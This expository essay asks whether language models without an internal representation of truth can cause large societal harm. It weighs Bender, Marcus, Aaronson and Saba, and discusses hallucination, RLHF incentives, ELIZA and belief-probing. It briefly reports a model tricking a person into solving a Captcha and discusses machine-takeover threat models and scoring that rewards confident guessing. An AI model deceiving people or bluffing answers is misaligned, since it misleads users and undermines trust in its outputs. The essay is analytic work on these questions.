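# Whether language models that do not represent truth can cause large societal harm

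## The two claims and the background they need

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around language models, which had prominent critics even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many of those critics make two claims. One is that a language model produces plausible text without representing what is true or false. The other is that language models will seriously damage society or are already doing so. Some readers find this combination odd, because a machine that does not represent truth sounds too limited to threaten a whole society. Judging the dispute requires knowing something about how developers build these programs and why the programs produce false statements.

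### How developers build a language model

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known critical paper on the subject, uses "language model" for any system that learns by predicting a piece of text from the text around it. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or single characters. The idea of such models dates from the 1940s. Early models used about five preceding words at most. Current models use a design called the transformer, which takes in far longer passages, and their output can stay on one topic for pages.

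Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the training procedure. It begins with a network whose internal numbers, the weights, are random. The program goes through a stretch of real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, using only the tokens before it. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights to make the real text more probable. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to it. A token at probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a token at 1/8 costs 3. For a text of T tokens, training tries to lower the average penalty, or loss:

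loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss on that page falls as the model raises the probability of "Sydney". Many more pages have "Canberra", and the loss on those pages falls as the model raises the probability of "Canberra". Truth therefore affects the predictions through how often, and in what settings, people write true things. The formula does not settle whether the weights come to encode anything beyond these patterns.

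Developers call this stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to train the model on billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

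Post-training turns the base model into a program that answers people. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Developers usually also train a second model to predict the ratings, because the process needs more ratings than people could provide. RLHF rewards answers that people like, and a rater who does not know the subject may well prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. Where a computer can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward the model for correct results instead.

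Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. But in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that these later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training the predictor. Calling a current model a next-word predictor correctly describes the first stage of its training but omits the second. It also omits the web access and other parts that a system such as ChatGPT adds to the model, which mean that an answer may rest on pages the system has just fetched.

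### Why a fluent sentence can be false

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Each of these answers has the right form. The model has learned from its training text that a date follows a question about a birthday, and 3 July fits. It has learned no pattern that connects this name to a particular date. A model can learn spelling rules because they recur in millions of sentences, but a private person's birthday may appear once or never, and no one could infer it from regularities in language. The model must still assign probability to possible answers, and any date it produces will read as fluently as the true one.

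A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is a *hallucination*. Errors and half-truths in the training text make hallucination worse, but Kalai and colleagues proved that clean text would not end it. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of statements that this procedure sorts wrongly is the misclassification rate. Then:

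rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is roughly the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which the paper argues is small after pre-training. The fraction is also small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So a base model that cannot separate true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

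Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and it reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to how developers grade their models. Most standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to do well on these tests teach it to guess.

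The paper compares the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. A student who bluffs on one question may know the answers to the next ten. Likewise, hallucinations prove that models produce fluent falsehoods, but they don't show whether anything inside a model differs between true and false statements.

### Two separate claims

The *no-truth claim* is that language models have no internal representation of truth or falsehood. The claim might still hold for a model that answers nine questions in ten correctly, if it did so only by imitating text that happened to be correct.

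The *large-harm claim* is that language models cause, or will cause, serious damage across a society and not only to individual users. The claim covers damage from any source, such as a model's errors, people misusing the model, or habits that millions of users fall into.

Neither claim entails the other. Someone could think that models represent truth very well and fear them as an excellent tool for propagandists, or think that models represent nothing and are a toy that will be forgotten. Many critics nevertheless accept both claims, and two well-known texts each contain both.

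The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in March 2021. Their argument starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings. The training text contains only the forms, so on this view the model never has access to the meanings, and human readers supply them. People in conversation constantly guess at each other's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same when they read a text by a stranger. They also do it with a model's output, although, Bender and colleagues argue, the program has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of its reader. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that a language model stitches together forms according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". *Stochastic* means that chance plays a part in the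 result.

That passage is about meaning rather than truth, but it leads quickly to the no-truth claim. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how the world is, so a system with no access to meanings and no model of the world could not represent a sentence as true. Anyone who rejects the no-truth claim therefore has to reject part of the paper's argument, most likely its denial that a model can form some picture of the world from text alone.

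The paper then describes harms that language models can cause. Models absorb racist and sexist associations from web text and reproduce them, so more readers see such text and later models train on it. People with "no investment in the truth of the generated text" can use models to produce it in bulk. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill message boards with such posts and make a recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. The paper also lists fluent mistranslation as a danger. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook greeting, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper presents these harms as risks and supports them with demonstrations and single cases.

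Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has long criticised the field's reliance on neural networks, stated the two claims closer together in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*. The magazine Communications of the ACM reprinted the post, with the date 12 December 2022, as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022). Marcus wrote that large language models "lack mechanisms for verifying truth" and that systems like ChatGPT "pose a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He attributed the threat to three facts in combination. The systems are unreliable, so one that is asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk might answer that it balances the milk's nutritional content. Anyone can automate them to produce misinformation. They also cost almost nothing to run, whereas Russian troll farms spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election. Marcus forecast a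 "tidal wave of misinformation" and saw the flood of wrong answers on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, as the start of it.

Marcus's sentence about truth is weaker than the parrot argument. A person in a locked room cannot check whether it is raining in Lima but may still have a correct belief about it. A model could likewise be unable to check a statement and still have an internal state that varies with whether the statement is true. As a remedy, Marcus proposed connecting language models to databases and older reasoning software. Web search now supplies some of that, but according to Bender and colleagues' argument, it would not give a model access to meaning.

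Both critics maintain their positions. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines". Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, describes current systems as often spectacularly correct and at other times bafflingly wrong, as in 2022, and attributes the trouble to their unreliability rather than to too much intelligence. Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot image "increasingly contested" and points to updates that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell each published in 2026.

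### What counts as societal harm

The large-harm claim needs a threshold, because otherwise a single bad answer would confirm it. Societal harm can be damage to institutions or knowledge that people share. Ruining Stack Overflow would qualify, since programmers everywhere use its answers. Societal harm can also be harm to individuals, if enough people are harmed to matter across a society. The arrest over a mistranslated greeting was a grave wrong to one man, and it would count towards the large-harm claim if such arrests were common or if police forces came to rely on such translations. Even a rare error can harm many people when a system is widely used. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026, so an error that hurt one user in ten thousand would hurt 70,000 people a week.

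Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and they treat malicious use and malfunctions separately. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for "risks of large-scale harm". The large-harm claim is closer to the Act's definition, because it is about the size of the damage and includes fraud and propaganda as well as honest use.

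A technology can also cause large damage without causing net damage. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, lists harms including fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and the loss of artists' income, and finds it easy to argue that the technology has been a net detriment. A reader could accept most of that list, believe that the benefits are greater, and still hold the large-harm claim.

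The large-harm claim could be true even if the fear of human extinction is groundless, since a society can suffer great harm without everyone dying. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely because people are too widely spread and too resilient for machines to kill them all. He does take catastrophe seriously, and gives as examples AI-designed pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure. In the same post he quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's fear is largely about future systems far more capable than people.

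The no-truth claim and the large-harm claim seem to conflict. A program that cannot tell truth from falsehood looks poorly suited to most purposes, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has accused critics who make both claims of inconsistency.

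## The argument that an unintelligent system cannot be a great danger

Aaronson made the accusation in two blog posts in the spring of 2023, during a dispute over the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people signed. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not act quickly. It mixes two sorts of worry. It asks whether machines should flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and take over all the jobs. It also asks whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in the same list as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines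 far cleverer than people.

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the signatories of the call for a six-month pause whether they had been ridiculing GPT as a stochastic parrot or a scam until about a week before they declared that it could be existentially dangerous. "How can you have it both ways?" he asked, adding that if the trouble with GPT-4 was stupidity, a smarter GPT-5 ought to be safer. Aaronson was working on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI that year, but he wrote only for himself.

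Aaronson thought extreme caution about AI "far from absurd" and wrote that one major tragedy might be enough to persuade him to support a pause. He also had some respect for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wanted a complete shutdown because he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky but found him consistent, because GPT-4 impressed Yudkowsky and terrified him for that reason. But Aaronson was confused by the people who signed the letter and went on belittling the technology.

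In the second post, *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson answered Hans Holander, a commenter who had repeatedly told him that GPT was a hoax with no true intelligence. Aaronson replied that if Holander was right, there was no reason to pause anything, because mere parrots would never form "grounded plans to take over the world" or help evil people form them. He added that customers would soon notice that the programs did not solve their problems and give them up. A reader objected that people have always spent resources on things that don't work, such as rain dances and Ponzi schemes, so a machine that only looks intelligent could still lead to bad outcomes.

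Aaronson made his charge most briefly in his answer to that reader. He wrote that some critics believe language models produce only rubbish and that the idea of their ever being intelligent is laughable, but also that they are incredibly dangerous and governments must regulate or ban them immediately. To reconcile these beliefs, he wrote, the critics seem to need an unstated third one, that "most people are complete morons" who will fall for an obvious scam and need the government to protect them from themselves. The remark, which ended with a grinning emoji, is a quip in a comment thread rather than a worked-out argument, but it states a common intuition very clearly.

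### The hidden premise

Turned into an argument against the large-harm claim, the quip runs as follows:

1. Language models are not intelligent and produce only rubbish.
2. A system can do great harm only if it is intelligent, or if most people mistake its rubbish for something valuable.
3. Most people will not make that mistake, or not for long.
4. Therefore language models cannot do great harm.

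The critics accept the opening premise but deny the conclusion, so they must reject another premise. Aaronson assumes that they will reject the one about people's good sense and thereby insult the public. They could instead reject the quip's unstated premise that great harm requires either intelligence or mass gullibility.

Later in the same thread, Aaronson came close to stating the hidden premise. A reader who signed as De Morgan wrote that it was just as hard to believe that chatbots were both a "galactic leap" and benign. Aaronson replied that his actual view was that "either they're a galactic leap or they're relatively benign". This implies that if language models are not a great leap in ability, they are relatively benign.

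Some of the best evidence against this argument is in Aaronson's own posts. He wrote that he would be less confused if the signatories also argued that the world should have paused the printing press to avert Europe's religious wars, and radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler. He meant to show how odd it would be to pause a technology on such grounds, but the comparison only works if presses and transmitters, which have no intelligence, plausibly contributed to those catastrophes.

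A defender could answer that a printing press is not rubbish. It did harm because it worked, making thousands of cheap copies for pamphleteers who knew what they wanted. This is a fair point, and it narrows the premise to the more believable claim that a machine without intelligence needs some other source of power, such as a capable user or very wide exposure.

The premise is also much more plausible for a machine takeover than for other harms to society. When Aaronson spells out the danger, he writes about plans to take over the world. Seizing control from people who resist would require planning and adapting, and a machine that produced only rubbish could do neither. But a technology can damage a society without controlling it. Seth Finkelstein, another commenter, told Aaronson that "dangerous" does not only mean Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.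 Showing that parrots cannot take over the world would not rule out fraud or a ruined source of information.

The premise about people's good sense also has problems. A swindler who writes to millions of people can do great harm even if most of them aren't fooled. The harm can also fall on someone other than the person fooled, as when Israeli police relied on a mistranslated greeting and arrested a man. Some harms require no one to be fooled. Tim McCormack pointed out in the comments that fake articles were already filling search results, and readers have to sort through these even if they recognise every one as fake.

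Aaronson did not dispute McCormack's examples, which also included scammers who imitate voices. He answered that it was "hardly a coincidence" that his main project that year was developing methods for telling bots from humans, such as watermarks in a model's text. He said a good solution could enormously reduce the use of language models for scams and misinformation. He thereby conceded that language models can cause these harms whether or not they are intelligent. The size of the harms and whether a pause was the right remedy remained in dispute.

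His prediction that customers will abandon a useless product is more plausible. It should hold where the person who uses the product can judge its quality and is harmed by its failures. A programmer whose code keeps crashing, for example, will look for another tool. But the prediction does not hold for a spammer, who needs text that looks as if a person wrote it and does not care whether it is true. The spammer has no commercial reason to stop, even though the text is worthless to the people who receive it.

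### Power and access

Marcus, who signed the letter and so seems an obvious target for Aaronson's question, had explained his position in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* just before the letter's official release. Some readers were surprised that he partly agreed with Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Marcus replied, "My beliefs have not in fact changed." He still thought that language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's, and called them an "off-ramp" on the road to it.

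His near-term worry was "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, which comes from systems that are unreliable but widely deployed. Wide deployment depends on both how many people use the software and what the software can access. He gave the example of Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software tool. He then rejected the premise that a system must be highly intelligent to be very dangerous. He wrote that people of ordinary intelligence have caused trouble throughout history, and that in many ways "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", which often means access. For example, he wrote that a "single idiot with the nuclear codes" could destroy the world.

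The nuclear example refutes the general premise that great harm takes great intelligence in whoever sets it off, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The idiot is dangerous because other people built the weapons and handed over the codes. Similarly, the danger from a mediocre model depends on what people connect it to and whether anyone can stop a mistake before it takes effect. Errors matter more in a program that can send payments and delete files than in a chatbot that only prints text for one reader, even if the program makes no more of them.

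In practice, power and intelligence are also less separate than Marcus's sentence suggests. People give access to systems that seem competent, and no company would let a random-number generator run its accounts. A system therefore has to be good at something, or seem to be, before it becomes mediocre AI in Marcus's sense.

Marcus's examples of crime also depend on abilities that language models have despite their errors. He cites a warning from Europol, the European police agency, that the models could make phishing emails faster to write and more authentic, and could imitate the style of particular people. He also cites OpenAI's observation that a model had tricked a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. He then turns to terrorism, nuclear war and deliberately spread pathogens. Marcus can use these examples because he calls the systems mediocre and unreliable,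 rather than worthless.

He said of the probability of catastrophe, "We have no earthly idea," and explained that the 1% figure he had given on Twitter was only a thought experiment. In his post, he answers the charge of inconsistency but does not show that catastrophe is likely.

Others took similar positions at the time. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI and had signed the letter, wrote that large models could be very dangerous without AGI or sentience, according to ForkLog. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that AI does not need superintelligence to pose important policy problems, and gave disinformation and inequality as examples.

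*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) also gives limited evidence of what the signatories in general feared. It is based on 143 emails to early signatories, which drew 37 contributions, including 21 personal conversations. A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people becoming attached to chatbots. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield called the whole business "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".

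The sample is small and self-selected, and Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course. Still, the study suggests that many signatories had societal harm in mind rather than takeover. It does not establish whether they had ever dismissed GPT as a parrot. Several described the systems as powerful, and those people never held the pair of beliefs that Aaronson found contradictory.

### The mind that readers imagine

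Bender and Gebru did not sign the letter. On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) dismissed much of it as "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Aaronson's question to the signatories was therefore not addressed to the people who coined the phrase he was quoting. But they do hold both that language models do not represent truth and that these models can cause large societal harm, so his three-belief version of the charge might still apply to them.

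In their statement, Gebru and colleagues attribute the harms to the people and corporations that deploy the systems. They list the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Much of this harm does not require a gullible public. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil 2023), a magazine profile of Bender, mentions workers in Kenya who earned $2 an hour reading and labeling appalling text so that OpenAI could filter it out. That work hurts the people who do it, whatever the public believes about the model.

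Synthetic media do cause harm partly through readers' mistakes, which Bender attributes to habit rather than stupidity. People have learned to make machines that produce text mindlessly, she told Weil, "but we haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it". The habit is sensible when a person wrote the text. Gebru and colleagues blame the industry for exploiting it. They argue that language inflating what the systems can do persuades people that a sentient being is behind the text, which leads them to trust the output and draws attention away from the companies responsible for it.

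In 2020, Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that makes the mechanism clearer. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies well enough to impersonate B. For a while A notices nothing. Then a bear attacks, and A asks for help making a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice.

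Bender and Koller told the story to show that form alone does not supply meaning. It also shows how the two claims can both be true. The octopus's ignorance is harmless in idle talk but dangerous when A's life depends on the answer. A reasonably turns to the octopus because its earlier replies were good. If its replies had been nonsense from the start, A would have stopped listening well before the bear arrived.

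The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered Weil another comparison. He called programs that pass for human "counterfeit people" and likened them to counterfeit money, which societies have long treated as a serious crime. A forged banknote does damage because it is worthless as money but passes for a real one. It also harms honest people, because shopkeepers who have been fooled become wary of genuine notes.

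Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make a similar argument about information in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give chance answers to yes-or-no questions. They call the output a "noxious and insidious pollutant" of the information ecosystem, which makes trustworthy sources harder to find and harder to trust. The logic is sound, because a pollutant can do harm without being intelligent, and this one also harms readers who can spot synthetic text. How much of it there is, and how much it lowers trust, are factual questions that the comparison cannot settle.

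Aaronson's charge is stronger against another part of the article. Hanna and Bender write that employers are laying people off and hiring them back at lower pay to correct the output of automated systems. A toy that answered at random would save an employer no work, because correcting it would take as long as starting from scratch. Either the output has some value as a first draft, or the employers have made a mistake that they should eventually discover. Employers could be using a weak technology as an excuse to cut wages, but it is harder to believe that a technology with no value will displace workers on a large scale for long.

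The LPE Project's sceptical essay *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* accepts this consequence. It argues that systems built on language models are often counterproductive where accuracy matters, and that fears of an AI "job apocalypse" are therefore as speculative as fears of extinction. Automation destroys jobs by making each worker more productive, and the essay denies that AI is doing this. Its economics is open to dispute, but its logic is consistent, because the threat it describes is a bubble, and people can lose a great deal of money on a product that does not work.

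### ELIZA and ordinary people

Bender's explanation has a precedent from the 1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that replied to sentences typed by a user. The program looked for keywords. Each keyword had templates that split the sentence into parts, and rules for putting some of those parts into a new sentence. Given "It seems that you hate me", one template picked out the words between "you" and "me", and the matching rule put them between "What makes you think I" and "you" to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Similarly, "I am BLAH" became "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant. When the program found no keyword, it made a remark with no content or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.

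ELIZA was not intelligent and did not represent truth, and Weizenbaum himself insisted that it was simple. His best-known set of rules hid its lack of knowledge by making it respond roughly like a certain kind of psychotherapist, who can act as if he knew almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that people credited to the program "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

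*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes the full 1966 paper's report that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum expected the program to stop seeming magical once he had explained it. But Korducki, in a history of the program, reports that users still attributed understanding and empathy to it after hearing how rudimentary it was. This casts doubt on Aaronson's prediction that everyone would soon see through a machine with nothing inside. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in the illusion of understanding because he worried it could lead people to believe a machine's judgments.

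Shrager's account also bears on the word "morons". He argues that the illusion comes from interpretation, the process by which people give meaning to whatever they experience, and not from any abnormal error. People could not function without this process. Conjuring tricks depend on it too, and no one thinks the audience is stupid. If Shrager is right, critics can reject Aaronson's third belief and still expect chatbots to mislead a great many people. But Shrager adds that people usually correct such mistakes easily when they matter, which supports Aaronson, at least where the user discovers the mistake in time.

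The evidence from ELIZA is limited. Weizenbaum wrote of "some subjects" and gave no numbers. Shrager believes Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, but the experiments he outlined never appeared, and little other research of that kind followed. ELIZA also did no great harm. Few people could use it, and it could only type. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said that "humans have not changed" since then but that the power of AI has. ELIZA supports Bender's point that a very simple program can mislead people, and its lack of consequences supports Marcus's point that reach and access turn an error into a large harm.

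### The case that only a mind can be dangerous

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna*, Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, defended the opposite view, that language models cannot be dangerous because they cannot decide which parts of the text they take in are true. The piece appeared on the blog of Communications of the ACM, the magazine that had reprinted Marcus's warning about misinformation. Aunt Edna stands for a person of ordinary common sense who has heard frightening news about AI. Saba accepts the no-truth claim but not Holander's hoax theory, since he calls language models a "monumental achievement".

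His argument begins with a definition. Hurricanes, rocks, knives and nuclear energy can all cause damage, but Saba does not count them as dangerous in the relevant sense. A dangerous entity has to be able to decide on a harmful goal and pursue it, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. The argument then goes as follows:

1. To pursue a harmful goal, an entity needs a plan made up of smaller goals.
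2. Before it moves on from one of these smaller goals, it must know that it has achieved it.
3. To know that, it must be able to tell what has become true.
4. A language model cannot tell what is true.
5. Therefore a language model cannot carry out the plan and is not dangerous.

Saba's argument is better than Aaronson's quip because it gives a reason why takeover should require more than fluent text. Anyone who tries to seize power has to notice which steps have worked. The argument also gives a critic who is sure that language models represent nothing about the world a good reason not to fear that one will take over. Hanna and Bender reach the same practical conclusion and call the rogue machine a "fantasy".

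The weak point in Saba's argument is the assumption that knowing whether a step has succeeded requires the kind of judgment he has in mind. A thermostat heats a room to 20 degrees and then switches the heating off without any such judgment. A plan needs a dependable signal that a step has worked, and other software can supply one. For example, if a model writes code and a second program runs it, the model can use an error message to detect that the step has failed. Saba writes of a "passive" statistical network, and his argument is strongest for a model that receives no feedback from the world. Adept was already raising money to build models that do receive it. A human criminal could also set the goal and check the steps, using the model only for the work in between.

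Saba also concludes more than his definition allows. He says that language models "can never be harmful", but grants in the next sentence that we might be gullible enough to trust everything they tell us and be harmed as a result. Even if we accept his definition, he has shown at most that a language model has no intentions, like a knife or nuclear energy, and governments regulate nuclear energy even though it has no intentions.

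### Which beliefs are consistent

Much of the confusion comes from treating several criticisms of language models as one. A useless model produces output that has no value for any purpose. An unreliable model is sometimes wrong, and users cannot easily tell when. A model without a truth representation lacks an internal state that varies with whether a statement is true and that the model uses to produce its output. An unintelligent model cannot reason and plan in unfamiliar situations. These faults can occur separately. For example, a pocket calculator is useful and reliable but not intelligent, while a gifted liar is intelligent and knows the truth but is unreliable. In his question to the signatories, Aaronson grouped together "unimpressive", "stochastic parrot", "lacking common sense" and "scam", which are different accusations.

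The table sets each criticism against the two meanings of danger. "Consistent" means only that both beliefs could be true together.

| Criticism | Danger as takeover | Danger as societal harm | Is the critic caught by Aaronson's charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | Inconsistent | Consistent for pollution, misplaced trust or wasted money; doubtful for lasting job losses | Hanna and Bender in Scientific American: partly, over jobs. LPE Project: no |
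| Unreliable | Consistent, if the system is very capable between its errors | Consistent | Marcus: no |
| No truth representation | Doubtful, because a plan needs to track what has happened | Consistent | Saba: no, because he denies the danger |
| No intelligence | Inconsistent | Consistent | Gebru and colleagues: no, because they mean societal harm |

The charge would fully apply to someone who called language models a worthless hoax and also feared that those same models would seize control. Aaronson does not name anyone who held both beliefs. Holander held the first, but Aaronson attributed the call for a pause to Holander's "fellow LLM skeptics". A sceptic could also consistently call today's models useless and fear a future system of a different design, but that fear would be a strange reason to pause language models in particular. If language models do not lead to AGI, as Marcus believes,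 pausing them does little to delay it, so his case for the pause has to rest mainly on the harm that mediocre systems can do.

Aaronson's question about the printing press is harder for Marcus to answer than the accusation of inconsistency. Many technologies have done serious damage, and governments rarely halted their development in advance. To justify a pause, a critic has to show that the damage from language models will be unusually large, fast or hard to undo. Gebru and colleagues have less to prove, because they asked for clear labels on synthetic media, disclosure of training data and accountability for the companies that build the systems. Governments already impose comparable duties on makers of food and medicines, and those duties don't depend on whether the product is intelligent.

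Only Saba's argument uses the claim that language models do not represent truth as evidence against danger, and it depends on what it means for a model to "decide" what is true. If deciding means consciously reflecting on one's own beliefs, as some of his examples suggest, a system might lack this ability and still track the world well enough to carry out a plan. If it means having an internal state that differs between true and false statements and affects what the model does next, researchers can look for that state inside a model.

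## What it would mean for a model to represent truth

Anyone who looks inside a model for a state that differs between true and false statements first has to decide what would count as finding one. People use "know" and "believe" in several senses, and critics and defenders of language models often have different senses in mind.

### Storing, registering, using and caring

A system stores a fact if someone can get the fact out of it. A printed encyclopedia, for example, stores the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that language models, like encyclopedias, photocopiers or printing presses, are a technology for passing on what people have written.

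A system registers whether a statement is true if something in the system changes with the statement's truth. The encyclopedia doesn't do this. If a reader writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in the margin, nothing in the book changes in response to the error, even though the right answer is on the same page. Similarly, a language model might always complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" but have no internal state that differs between reading a true sentence about the capital and reading a false one.

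A system uses truth if what it registers about a statement's truth affects its output. If a newspaper's fact-checker marks every article as true or false in a file that the editor never opens, the paper registers which articles are false but prints them anyway. Similarly, a model's internal numbers might differ between true and false statements as a by-product of some other computation, and that difference might not affect later processing.

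A system cares about truth if it aims to say true things even when a falsehood would serve it just as well. A car salesman on commission may know which of his claims are true, and may give the right mileage because the buyer can check it, but he would say something false whenever that sold more cars. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech without concern for the truth bullshit, which is a different fault from ignorance.

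A system does not have to acquire these four things in order. For example, a sincere witness with a bad memory cares about the truth but still gets it wrong. Representing truth requires only registering and using. A model's correct answers therefore do not refute the claim that it doesn't represent truth, since they may show only that it stores facts. Its indifference to truth does not support the claim either, since a salesman can be indifferent to truth and still be well informed.

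### Four conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that researchers should look for a mechanism that labels a sentence true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence, and that the model uses along with other information to work out its output.

Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on a language model. An economist can offer a person a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, and infer from the choice which the person thinks is more likely. A model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. Asking the model is also unreliable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that the reasons models give for their choices often differ from the factors that best predict those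 choices. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which no one can do with a brain. The numbers that a model computes while it processes a text are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations, without the text, to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is true.

Suppose that a probe seems to read off truth. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for saying that it has found something like belief.

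*Accuracy* requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on settled questions, where the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone learning to interpret a stranger's language would likewise start with whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy. But on settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Negations are therefore a good test. A probe that reads "Paris is the capital of France" as true should read "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. An early probe that had looked impressive failed this test when Herrmann and Levinstein tried it.

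*Coherence* requires the probe's readings to be consistent with one another. If the probe finds belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should also find belief in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and the order of the two halves should make no difference. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probe should not find confident belief in both. Coherence is not enough to show that a probe has found truth, because a consistent novel is coherent too, and the probe might have found "true in the story" instead of "true".

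*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading a model to work across subjects. A probe trained on the locations of cities should also work on the relative size of numbers. If it does, researchers have some reason to trust it on questions they cannot answer themselves, which is where they most want to know what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this condition as pragmatic. A model might track truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers, and it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. Failing uniformity is therefore weaker evidence that a model does not represent truth than failing accuracy is.

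*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and that it could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then alter its activations so that the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found a state that the model does not use.

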